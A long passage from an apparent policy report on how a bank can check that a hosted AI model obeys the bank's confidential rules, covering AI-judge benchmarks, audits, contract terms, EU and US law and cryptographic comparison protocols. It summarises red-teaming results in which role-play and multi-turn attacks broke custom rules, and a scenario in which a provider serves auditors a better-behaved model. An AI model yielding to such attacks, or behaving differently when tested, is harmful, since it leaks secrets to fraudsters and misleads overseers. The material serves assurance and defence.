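Attempts to use contracts for AI agents have run into the same difficulties. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three contracts for robots and other agents. One covers the user's instructions and the applicable policies, another covers the surroundings, and the last covers the agent's movements. Each holds with a stated probability and supplies the assumption for the next. The open problems it lists include estimating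 these probabilities from data that are not independent and keeping the contracts valid when conditions drift after launch.

### Comparing rules written in prose

The calculation for R1 assumed that both sides mean the same thing by "personal data". Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) point out in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* that a computer can check the coverage condition only if it can check whether one set lies within another. This is possible for rules written in certain logical languages. Narter, Zhao and Incer (October 2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended the calculations, including the quotient, to some rules about events over time, such as "if a hazard is close, the car must be stopping at the next step". However, behaviour policies are mostly written in ordinary English, and Bensalem and colleagues list translating such policies into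 a form that software can verify as another unsolved problem.

Vague terms are the most obvious problem. Suppose the provider also promised that its model keeps a deployer's confidential instructions secret, and the bank wrote the amount in R3 into those instructions. If the model never mentioned the amount but confirmed that a slightly smaller payment would go through unchecked, the provider and the bank could reasonably disagree about whether it had kept the secret. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives a real example, in which Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as judge, could not decide whether some responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec did not make clear whether a disclaimer made an answer to a sensitive request safe enough.

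The bank can look for such differences by collecting responses that follow the public rule and checking whether any break the private one. One violation in a conversation the bank expects shows that the certificate does not cover the private rule. If the bank finds none, it has some evidence of coverage but no proof. The result also depends on the judge, and recent tests of AI judges are discouraging.

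*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a conversation and a policy could list every rule that the conversation broke. It used 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, including fraud and privacy. With policies of about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when the policies included exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, and to 12.9% when they were rewritten in invented terminology. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7% on the same three tests. An exact match is a strict standard, since conversations broke five to seven rules on average. But a bank's private policy is also likely to have exceptions and in-house terms that no model has seen before.

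The mistakes were often ones a careful human reader would avoid. Models sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement it had only quoted or denied. They also applied exceptions because one phrase resembled the exception's wording, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. Asking about one rule at a time helped with exceptions and conditions, raising GPT-5.5's exact matches on those policies from 35.3% to 51.5%, but made little difference with the invented terminology.

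A bank that does not want to send its rules to another company would need a judge it can run on its own machines. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested how well six open models could check 225 requests to an AI system for compliance with nine company policies. The best result was 55.1% correct. About 53% of the requests broke no policy, so a program that approved everything would have done almost as well.

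Policies can also conflict. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for lunch options suitable for diabetes, when one rule allows the chatbot to describe products and another forbids personal medical advice. A good reply describes the products and leaves out the advice. The study had Gemini 3 Flash judge 200 responses to such questions and compared its verdicts with human ones. When given the whole policy, the model agreed with people in 56.5% of cases and caught only 26% of the bad responses. When given a short note for each question, listing what a reply had to include and avoid, it agreed in 80.5% of cases and caught 70%. It would therefore help the bank to write such notes for its test questions in advance.

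Some violations cannot be detected reliably from the text alone. Whether "we're still looking into your payment" breaks R2 depends on whether the account is under review, which a judge cannot know from the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the agent cannot see the deciding fact, such as a contact's status. The bank's judge would therefore need access to the account records.

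Even when the wording is clear, the choice of judge affects the violation rate. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o's violation rate on the strict rules in OpenAI's Model Spec was 22.5% with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, 35.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 42.5% with GPT-5.4, though all three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The three judges in *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, also agreed on which chatbots were better, but one judge's average score on a five-point scale was 3.10 and another's was 4.17. In their tests of providers' guidelines, Ahmed and colleagues found Gemini 2.0 Flash to be the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest. According to *MCJudgeBench* (2026), most judge models also tend to pass responses that only partly meet a requirement.

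A stable ranking may be enough to choose between two models, but R1 requires a number. If a different judge can nearly double a violation rate, a limit of 0.499% leaves no real margin below 0.5%.

The bank's lawyers could compare the two policies instead, and they would probably handle exceptions better than a model does. But the certificate's figures depend on how the provider's judge interpreted the provider's policy, and the lawyers might interpret it differently. For an important rule, the bank should ask to see the instructions the provider gave its judge.

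Many private rules may not be about the model at all. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked a panel of three models which ones an assistant could keep or break in a single response. The panel accepted 68% of the obligations in the two AI companies' policies but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulation, because regulators mostly place duties on firms. A human expert who checked a sample thought the panel had wrongly rejected many rules from the companies' policies, so the real gap is probably wider. If the bank copied its compliance manual into its private policy, no test of a model could show whether most of the rules were being kept.

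### How well models follow custom rules

A buyer might hope that a model that behaves well in general will also follow the bank's rules. In the Nvidia study *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 invented company policies from 30 industries. One policy is for a school's assistant that must not edit students' essays, which most chatbots do readily. The researchers kept 1,100 rules that a judge could check from the conversation alone and asked six models directly for things the rules prohibited.

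The models clearly broke the rules in 10% to 19% of responses without the policy in their instructions, and in less than 4% with it. If borderline cases count, the range without the policy rises to 38% to 65%. A standard moderation model, which checks for violence, abuse and similar harms, flagged at most 0.4% of the responses in either case. A certificate based on that kind of moderation would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model follows rules like R2 and R3.

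In these results, the model follows a custom rule much better when the rule is in its instructions. But if the bank puts its rule there, a provider that hosts the model can see it, and the bank may no longer meet the certificate's conditions.

Instructions were not enough against a determined user. Varshney and colleagues had other AI models plan attacks on each rule, with up to five strategies of up to seven turns each, and counted the rule as broken if any strategy worked. The attacks broke 25% of the rules for GPT-4o and 84% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Role-play and requests for made-up documents worked especially well. When there was no attacker and a few permitted questions led up to a prohibited one, five of the six models failed about as often as they did on single questions. The high attack rates therefore don't reliably predict how often ordinary customers would see failures.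 They matter more for R3, because a fraudster has good reason to try repeatedly.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On a small sample of GPT-4o's conversations, the AI judge and human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experienced annotators reached only 0.73 with each other, so a bank that replaced the AI judge with people would still have to resolve some disagreements.

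The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have trouble with custom rules too. Liu and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 and 2026, using 30 invented companies. They compared questions involving several rules with simpler versions involving one rule each. On the simpler questions, five models had error rates between 2% and 4%. On the combined questions, the rates for all nine ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27%. Most models did worst when they had to ask for something, such as proof of identity, before answering. The judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates may well be higher.

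Liu and colleagues designed these questions to be difficult. Two test models failed on 32% of the questions written with their method and only 4% of those a model wrote from the same policies without it, so the violation rate again depends heavily on the prompts. But combined questions are common in practice. In 1,000 labelled exchanges from real company chatbots, 48% involved more than one policy, and these went wrong about three times as often as the others. Liu and colleagues also wrote 90 combined questions for the public chatbots of three American cities, and the chatbots got 44 wrong.

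The bank's customers will also ask questions that involve more than one rule. "Why is my $9,000 transfer on hold, and would $7,000 have gone through?" involves both R2 and R3, and the customer still deserves a helpful reply. If the provider had tested each rule only with questions about that rule, this question would lie outside A, and even good certificates for both rules would not cover it.

Published results may still help the bank choose a model. Rhodes and Singer tested four models on every rule they had kept from the two companies' policies, and the models ranked in the same order on both. They found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's policy better than a competitor's. A model that does well on one company's rules may therefore be a sensible candidate for another's, although the bank's rules could differ more from these two policies than the two policies differ from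 each other.

Some newer models also seem to resist pressure better than the ones Varshney and colleagues tested. When Rhodes and Singer replaced plain requests with adversarial ones, GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 21 points on a 100-point scale, while two Claude models scored about the same as before. But these were single messages, and a fraudster trying to find the amount in R3 could send several in the same conversation.

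## Relying on an auditor and on contract terms

Companies had ways to check each other's confidential records long before enclaves existed. For example, a drug company that licenses a patent owes royalties on its sales but does not want the patent's owner to read its books. The contract therefore often lets an independent accountant read them and tell the owner only whether the company paid the right amount. The bank and the provider could similarly show an auditor the provider's test records and the bank's rules, and ask for a verdict on each rule that the certificate leaves uncovered.

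### The audit, step by step

The three parties sign an agreement on what the auditor may see, what it may report and who receives the report. The bank then gives the auditor its rules, with definitions, examples of good and bad replies, and an estimate of how often its customers ask each kind of question. The provider hands over its test records, including the prompts, the responses and its judge's instructions. The auditor works out which rules it can check from these records, runs new tests for the rest and reports its verdicts. Finally, it deletes both sides' files, apart from a sealed copy for use in a dispute.

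Suppose the certificate guarantees only that the model discloses personal data in at most 1% of responses, while the provider's confidential records show 8 disclosures in 3,000 tests. That result meets R1, with an upper confidence limit of 0.48%, but the auditor can also check which tests produced the disclosures. Suppose 6 of the 8 came from 300 tests that asked about somebody else's account. The rate is then 2% for those tests and 0.07% for the other 2,700. If such questions make up 20% of the bank's traffic, twice their share of the tests, the expected rate in the app is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.07%, or about 0.46%. This is too close to R1's limit for 3,000 tests to establish that the model meets it, so the auditor should run more tests before passing the model. Neither company could do this calculation alone, because it uses both the provider's test records and the bank's traffic data.

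For R2 and R3, the auditor has to write new questions and put them to the model. The report should give the number of tests beside each verdict, because a run with no violations only puts an upper limit on the violation rate, and that limit depends on how many tests were run.

A human auditor can also ask the bank what a rule means and look up facts that aren't in the conversation, such as whether an account was under review.

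### How each party could cheat

The provider might hand over the records of its best test run and leave out the others. It might also connect the auditor to a more careful version of the model than customers get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The auditor can guard against both problems by copying the records directly from the provider's systems and sending some of its questions through an ordinary customer account opened in another name.

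The bank could cheat too. It might ask the auditor whether the violation rate is below 0.5%, then 0.4%, then 0.3%, to work out the rate, which the provider wants to keep secret. The agreement can prevent this by allowing only one check per rule for each model version. The bank might also tighten a rule after seeing the results, to get out of a contract it regrets. The bank can rule this out by giving the provider a salted hash of its rules before the tests begin.

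The auditor's own mistakes are the hardest to catch, because the bank cannot see the test records and the provider cannot see the rules, so neither can check the verdict. If the auditor skips half the work or misreads R2, the report will still look normal to both. They could pay a second auditor to repeat a random part of the work from the sealed copy, but that would let another firm see the secrets.

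### Independence and liability

An auditor may favour whoever pays it. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under this system, auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

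The bank could reduce the pressure on the auditor to favour the provider by choosing the auditor itself from a list the provider has approved, and by splitting the fee. Some pressure would remain, because few firms have the skills to test advanced models, and those firms depend on the providers for access. An auditor that fails one provider's model might worry about getting its next job.

The bank should also check whether it could sue the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a firm of accountants had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on the certificate lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence because the lender was not their client. Many American courts have since relaxed this rule, but the bank can avoid the argument by signing the auditor's engagement letter as a client.

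Even then, the letter will probably limit the auditor's liability to its fee or a small multiple of it. If the fee is $80,000 and fraudsters who learn the amount in R3 take $3 million, the bank will recover very little of its loss. The bank would also have to show that the auditor was careless, since a careful auditor can pass a model that later fails. The threat of a lawsuit gives the auditor a reason to work properly, but the bank can't count on a lawsuit to cover its loss.

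### The example of SOC 2 reports

Software companies already give their customers confidential audit reports. A payroll service, for example, holds salary and bank details for its customers' employees. Each customer wants to know that the data are safe, but the service cannot let thousands of customers inspect its systems, so it hires an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 report, following the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the service's security controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures they found.

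The service normally sends these restricted-use reports only to customers, prospective customers and others who understand how it works, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. It can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, that omits the detailed tests. An AI provider could likewise publish its certificate and show the bank a fuller report in confidence.

SOC 2 reports also list the controls the customer has to operate. The payroll service may keep strangers out of its systems, but it cannot know that a customer dismissed an employee last week, so the customer has to close that employee's account. If it does not, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for that customer. A behaviour certificate needs a similar list, which might require the bank to leave the temperature at its standard setting, keep the provider's safeguards on and put its own filter between the model and the bank's customers.

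A buyer can easily miss the gaps in a report of this kind. If the payroll service runs on another company's cloud, the auditor may leave out the cloud company's controls. A report on the year to September also does not cover December. The service may cover the months since the report period with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but its own managers write that letter and the auditor does not check it.

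SOC 2 criteria are public and the same for everyone, so the auditor can do the work once and the service can send the report to all its customers, whereas the bank's rules are secret and apply to one customer. Accountants offer another service that fits this better, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client specifies the checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. For example, the bank could specify 3,000 questions about fraud reviews and ask how many of the answers broke R2. The bank would have to pay for this itself, and again for every new version of the model.

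### Terms the bank needs in its contract

An audit covers one version of the model on the day of the test. The bank also needs promises about what happens afterwards, which might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Warranty | Version 4.2, with the listed settings, discloses personal data in at most 0.5% of its responses to the bank's customers |
| Notice of changes | The provider gives 60 days' notice before it changes or withdraws version 4.2 or its standard safeguards |
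| Right to test | The bank or its auditor may send 10,000 test questions for each version through an ordinary account |
| Secrecy of tests | The provider does not store the questions or answers, let its staff read them or train models on them |
| Remedies | If a rule fails, the bank may leave without penalty and recover its fees and the cost of switching |

The warranty has to name the model version and settings because the provider could otherwise replace the model and still claim to be keeping its promise. It also has to define a breach. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 random conversations after launch and finds 8 disclosures, a rate of 0.8% against a limit of 0.5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would produce 8 or more disclosures about 13% of the time, so the provider could reasonably attribute the result to chance.

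The contract can settle this beforehand by fixing the sample size and the number of failures that counts as a breach. If 10 failures in 1,000 conversations count as a breach, a model exactly at the permitted failure rate would fail the check about 3% of the time, but a model with twice that rate would pass nearly half the time. If the threshold is 35 failures in 5,000 conversations, the model at the permitted rate would still fail about 3% of the time, and the check would catch the worse model about 99% of the time, though the bank has to pay for judging the extra conversations.

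R2 and R3 are harder to test than R1 but easier to enforce, because a single conversation that breaks either rule proves a breach.

If the model reveals the amount in R3, the bank has to change the amount and look for fraud it may have missed. This may cost far more than the bank can recover, because software suppliers usually limit their liability to the fees paid over a period such as a year. For R3, the right to switch models quickly may be worth more to the bank than the right to claim damages.

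### Warranties for rules the provider has not read

The bank could ask for a warranty that covers R3 without showing R3 to the provider. It would write its rules in a schedule, add a salt and print the hash of the salted schedule in the contract. The provider would promise that the model follows "the rules in the schedule with this hash", and the auditor would keep a sealed copy. If a dispute arose, an arbitrator would open the schedule in private and recompute the hash to check whether the bank had altered the rules since signing.

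A careful provider would probably refuse to promise compliance with a hidden rule, since it could neither train the model on the rule nor estimate the cost of the promise. It would also have no protection against an unreasonable rule. For example, if the schedule banned the letter "e", the bank could demand its money back at any time. The contract could reduce this risk by publicly describing the kind of rule allowed, such as "limits on what the model reveals about accounts and transactions", and having the auditor confirm that every rule in the schedule fits the description.

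A court also might not enforce such a promise. Courts often hold people to terms that they signed without reading. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner who had bought a faulty cigarette machine lost her claim because of small print on the order form she had signed. Unlike the provider, she could have read the terms, although the provider knew it could not read the schedule and signed anyway, presumably with legal advice. Enforcing the rule would also mean disclosing it at least to the provider's lawyers, who could hardly defend the claim without reading it.

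A better solution is for the provider to agree that the bank may leave with a refund if the auditor reports a failure against the hidden rules within 30 days of any new version. House buyers often have a similar right to withdraw if an inspection disappoints them, and the seller does not need to know whether they care most about the roof or the drains. The provider would know the most it could lose, and the bank would keep R3 secret. The bank would give up the right to claim damages for fraud losses, but it probably could not have obtained that right anyway.

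### Testing through the ordinary API

The bank can also test the model without an auditor by sending its questions through the provider's API, the interface that business customers' software uses to access the model, and judging the answers itself. The provider promises not to keep the questions. This is by far the cheapest arrangement, and the bank needs only an account and a contract.

Trask and colleagues accept that no-logging rules and strict contracts have long kept outside evaluators' test questions confidential. But the questions still reach the provider in plain text, so the bank relies on every system that handles them. An engineer might switch on extra logging to find a fault, or a misuse filter might save a question about avoiding bank checks because it looks like fraud. If another team later collects those logs for training, the provider has broken its promise without anyone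 intending to.

A provider may also have to keep data that it meant to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversation logs for a copyright case brought by news publishers. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, which is a good reason to get such an agreement.

The bank would probably never find out about a leak. It can look for signs by sending only half its questions now and keeping the rest until the provider releases a new model. If that model does much better on the old half than on the unused half, the provider may have trained it on the old questions. This check needs many questions and can detect a leak only after it has happened.

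The bank can also reduce what a leak would reveal. To test R3, it can put a false amount, such as $6,200, in the model's instructions and see whether a persistent customer can extract it. The provider learns that the bank has a threshold, which it could have guessed, but not the real figure. For R2, the bank can hide its 500 questions about fraud reviews among 5,000 about lost cards and opening hours. Somebody reading all the questions might still notice the pattern.

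An enclave's extra protection therefore matters most when the questions themselves are secret and the bank wants to reuse them for years. A bank that can write new questions for each version, using invented amounts, may reasonably decide that a no-retention promise is enough.

### What the law requires

European law gives the bank a right to some information about the model, but not to the results of tests against its own rules. The current text of Article 53 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's page *Article 53*, covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must give companies that build the models into their own systems enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, subject to trade secret protection. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article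 53*.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, size and architecture, and information about its training and testing data. They do not include a violation rate or any other result of a behaviour test. The provider must record its evaluation results in a separate document, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see.

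The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes a little further. According to the copy in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to answer customers' requests for additional information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The customer must need the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The bank could use this to ask how often the model disclosed personal data in the provider's tests, though the provider could still cite trade secrets. The bank should not ask about R2 or R3, because the question would reveal the rule.

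The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. In it, signatories make almost exactly the promise the bank wants, agreeing not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. But the promise protects independent evaluators who test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A bank testing its own fraud rules would have to negotiate the same protection.

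Article 25 creates stronger duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets a loan, but the bank's customer-service app is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can also ask the original supplier for the system's known failure modes and for access to test it. The supplier doesn't have to provide these if it has clearly said that customers must not make that change.

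These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It also allowed authorities to fine companies that breach the duties.

Even then, a supplier could decline to help with a rule like R3, because it is the bank's own rule. The duty covers only what the customer needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. The paper does support the use of auditors, suggesting that suppliers could show highly sensitive information to a trusted private third party, which would verify it and keep it confidential. Article 25 does not provide for this, so the parties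 would have to arrange it by contract. Schnurr proposes that the AI Office include it in the model contract terms that the Act allows the office to publish.

Schnurr also discusses customers who rent a model through a cloud company and so have no contract with the model's developer. The paper recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts. A bank in this position would need the cloud company to obtain the warranty and the secrecy promise from the developer and extend them to the bank.

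The US federal government has begun to write rules about model behaviour into its own purchasing contracts. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to ensure that their contracts for language models address two principles. As Chan describes them, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and be open about any ideological judgements. The Department of Energy (2026) turned the memo into mandatory department-wide policy in May.

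Under an OMB memo, federal agencies have to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document with evaluation scores, user guides and a way to report bad answers, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as weights, Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports. The memo expires in December 2027 and does not bind private companies. The government's principles are public, so its contracts do not have to deal with hidden rules. But these contracts show that a large buyer can make a model's behaviour a condition of the contract without seeing the weights.

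### The six companies that promised to hire auditors

Large providers may soon have outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

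These auditors will assess whether each company's controls work, particularly against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. They will not check the bank's rules. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a pass at one company may mean something different at another. An auditor that already has access to a provider's systems could presumably check a customer's private rule at a lower cost than a newcomer. But the provider would be its main client, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that this should concern the bank.

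### Replacing the auditor with a program

*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, 2007) proposes replacing the human auditor with a computer. In its example, a carmaker buying software wants to check the source code, the human-readable text of the program, but the supplier will deliver only the finished program. The carmaker could send a trusted expert to live at the supplier's factory and run any checks it wants, while the supplier reads all the expert's outgoing mail and never lets the expert leave. Since few people would accept those terms, the paper gives the job to a server called the amanat, after the noble hostages whom rulers once exchanged to guarantee a treaty.

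The protocol works like this:

1. The customer puts a secret signing key in the server, which then goes to the supplier's site. Every message in or out passes through the supplier.
2. Both sides agree on the checking software. The customer signs it so that the supplier cannot swap it for another version.
3. The supplier gives the server its source code. The server checks the code, builds the finished program from it, and signs the program and the verdict together.
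4. The supplier reads the result, repeats the computation to confirm that the output contains nothing else, and decides whether to send it on.
5. The customer checks the signature. If it is valid, the verdict and the program came from the same source code.

The signature could still carry a hidden message. Digital signatures of this kind include a random number, and a dishonest server could choose one that encodes part of the source code. The server therefore has to choose all its random numbers before it sees the code. It gives them to the supplier in encrypted form, because a supplier that knew them in advance might be able to forge signatures. When the server uses a number, it reveals that number's key so the supplier can check that the server chose it earlier.

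Chaki and colleagues proved that the customer learns nothing about the source code beyond what the program and the verdict reveal, even if the customer has unlimited computing power. The proof that the supplier cannot forge a verdict, however, relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and requires that the supplier cannot open the server and copy the key. The server could be kept in a sealed, regularly inspected box at the supplier's site, or with a hosting company, which would need no software expertise. An enclave can now replace the sealed box, as in the pilot that Trask and colleagues ran.

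The protocol also provides for a later lawsuit, in which a court could order the supplier to produce source code that matches the program and the verdict. The supplier might hand over a scrambled version with no comments and meaningless names. To prevent this, the server can reject code that looks scrambled and add a hash of the original to the verdict. A provider's certificate could include a hash of the model's weights in the same way.

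The protocol would need some changes to handle behaviour tests. It lets a supplier withhold a verdict it dislikes, revise the code and try again. That does no harm when the check is a mathematical proof, because code that breaks the policy can't pass however many times the supplier tries. But a model that narrowly breaks R1 might pass a random test on the fifth attempt. The supplier also provides the random numbers for such tests along with the code, so a dishonest provider could pick numbers that select easy questions. The bank would have to choose the numbers itself after the provider had committed to its weights, and the server would have to report every attempt.

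The protocol also protects only the supplier's secrets. The supplier can see which properties the server checks, and it must run the checking software itself to confirm that nothing leaks. The bank could use an amanat for R1 if it were willing to reveal the 0.5% limit, but it could not use one for R3, because the provider would read the amount.

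## Comparing two secrets with two-party computation

Suppose an auditor has tested the provider's model in 40 categories, such as personal data, medical advice and confidential instructions, and signed a table giving an upper bound on the violation rate in each. The provider keeps the table confidential. The bank secretly requires at most 0.50% for personal data, which is R1, and at most 0.20% for confidential instructions, as a rough screen before it pays for tests of R3. The bank should learn only whether the table meets both limits. The provider should learn nothing, not even which categories the bank asked about.

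The auditor could make this comparison by hand if it could see the bank's condition. With two-party computation, the auditor signs one table for all the provider's customers and never reads any customer's rules.

### Turning the condition into a circuit

The two sides first write the comparison as a circuit, a fixed list of simple operations on bits, called gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

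Rates can be stored as whole numbers of hundredths of a percent, so 0.48% becomes 48. The largest possible value, 10,000, fits in 14 bits, so the provider's table of 40 rates takes 40 × 14 = 560 bits. The bank's secret is two 6-bit category numbers and two 14-bit limits, 40 bits in all. The circuit uses the first category number to pick a rate from the table and compares that rate with the first limit. It does the same with the second category number and limit, then combines the two results with an AND gate.

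Most of the circuit's AND gates are used to pick the rates. The circuit cannot read only entry 7, because that would reveal the category. It has to process the whole table, choosing between entries two at a time until one is left, which takes 39 choices of 14 bits. Each bit needs one AND gate, so picking a rate takes 546 AND gates and comparing it takes 14. The whole circuit has 1,121 AND gates. It also contains XOR gates, which output 1 if their inputs differ, but these take almost no work in modern versions of the method.

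### One gate in full

The standard method is garbled circuits, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. The provider encrypts, or garbles, the circuit, and the bank evaluates it.

Take the last gate. Its left input is 1 if the personal data rate passes, its right input is 1 if the other rate passes, and its output is the verdict. For each of these three wires the provider picks two long random strings, called labels, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Call them L0 and L1 for the left wire, R0 and R1 for the right wire, and S0 and S1 for the output. The provider then encrypts an output label four times:

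| Left input | Right input | Output | What the provider encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | S0, using L0 and R0 as keys |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | S0, using L0 and R1 as keys |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S0, using L1 and R0 as keys |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | S1, using L1 and R1 as keys |

It shuffles the four encrypted labels and sends them without the other columns. The bank reaches this gate with one label for each input, say L1 and R0, which together decrypt only the entry containing S0. In Henzinger and colleagues' software, each output label ends in 100 ones before encryption, so the bank can try all four entries and recognise the one that decrypted correctly.

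In the middle of a circuit, the bank would use S0 as a key for the next gate without knowing whether it stood for 0 or 1. The provider reveals what the labels mean only for the last wire, so the bank learns that the table failed but not which limit it failed.

The bank also needs labels for the circuit's inputs. For the 560 bits of the table, the provider sends the labels that match its figures, which look random to the bank. The bank's own 40 bits are harder to handle. If the provider sent both labels for each bit, the bank could rerun the circuit with other categories and limits until it had worked out the table, but if the bank asked for only the label it needed, it would reveal the bit to the provider.

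Oblivious transfer solves this. In the version Henzinger and colleagues use, the bank sends two public keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and the provider encrypts one label with each. The keys must multiply to a number the provider chose, so the bank cannot know both private keys. The bank decrypts the label it needs, and the provider cannot tell which one it decrypted. They repeat this for each of the 40 bits.

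After that, the bank works through the gates on its own computer and doesn't have to tell the provider the result. The provider should still limit the number of checks, since each result helps the bank narrow down the figures in the table.

### Hiding the rule as well as the numbers

The provider has to know the circuit to garble it. In the example this reveals very little, because the categories and limits are inputs, and the same circuit would work for any two categories and their limits. But if the bank had wired categories 7 and 23 directly into the circuit, the provider could have read them off. Ordinary two-party computation hides the inputs but not the function, which matters for a bank whose rule has an unusual form, such as a limit on one rate plus twice another.

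Private function evaluation hides the function too, usually by garbling a universal circuit, which can imitate any circuit up to a certain size. *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this turns the private function into another private input, and the work required then depends largely on the size of the universal circuit. For a rule with n gates, that size grows in proportion to n log n.

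Henzinger and colleagues avoid the universal circuit with a method that builds on one by Katz and Malka. The bank designs the circuit using only NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. All the gates then look alike, and the provider learns only how many there are. But a label leaving one gate has to work as a key for the next, which is difficult because the provider does not know which gate is next.

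The bank solves this with powers of numbers. Suppose it assigns the number 2 to the wire leaving a gate. It picks a secret exponent, 3, and assigns 2³ = 8 to the wire entering the next gate. The provider receives both numbers among many others and cannot tell that they belong together. It picks its own secret exponent, say 4, to represent the value 1, and raises every number to that power. The two wires' labels for 1 are then 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴ = 4,096. When the bank obtains 16 from the first gate, it cubes that number to get 4,096, the label it needs for the next gate. The real protocol uses numbers with hundreds of digits and keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime, so that neither side can work out the other's exponents.

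Because the wiring is secret, the bank can connect the two categories directly to the comparisons and skip the selection step. Its condition then needs fewer than 100 NAND gates, and the bank can add dummy gates to hide the true number. In tests on an ordinary personal computer, circuits of 89 to 146 gates took 0.23 to 0.30 seconds, while one with 7,127 gates took about 19 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues consider circuits of around 100,000 gates feasible.

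The protocol is designed for repeated checks. After the setup, the monitored system sends only one message per round. The circuit can also carry hidden information from one round to the next. In one test, the rule required that an office building never contain fewer employees of type A than of type B, and the running totals stayed hidden from both sides. A provider could report its violation counts every week in the same way, and the bank could check them against a secret rule such as "never more than 20 in any four weeks".

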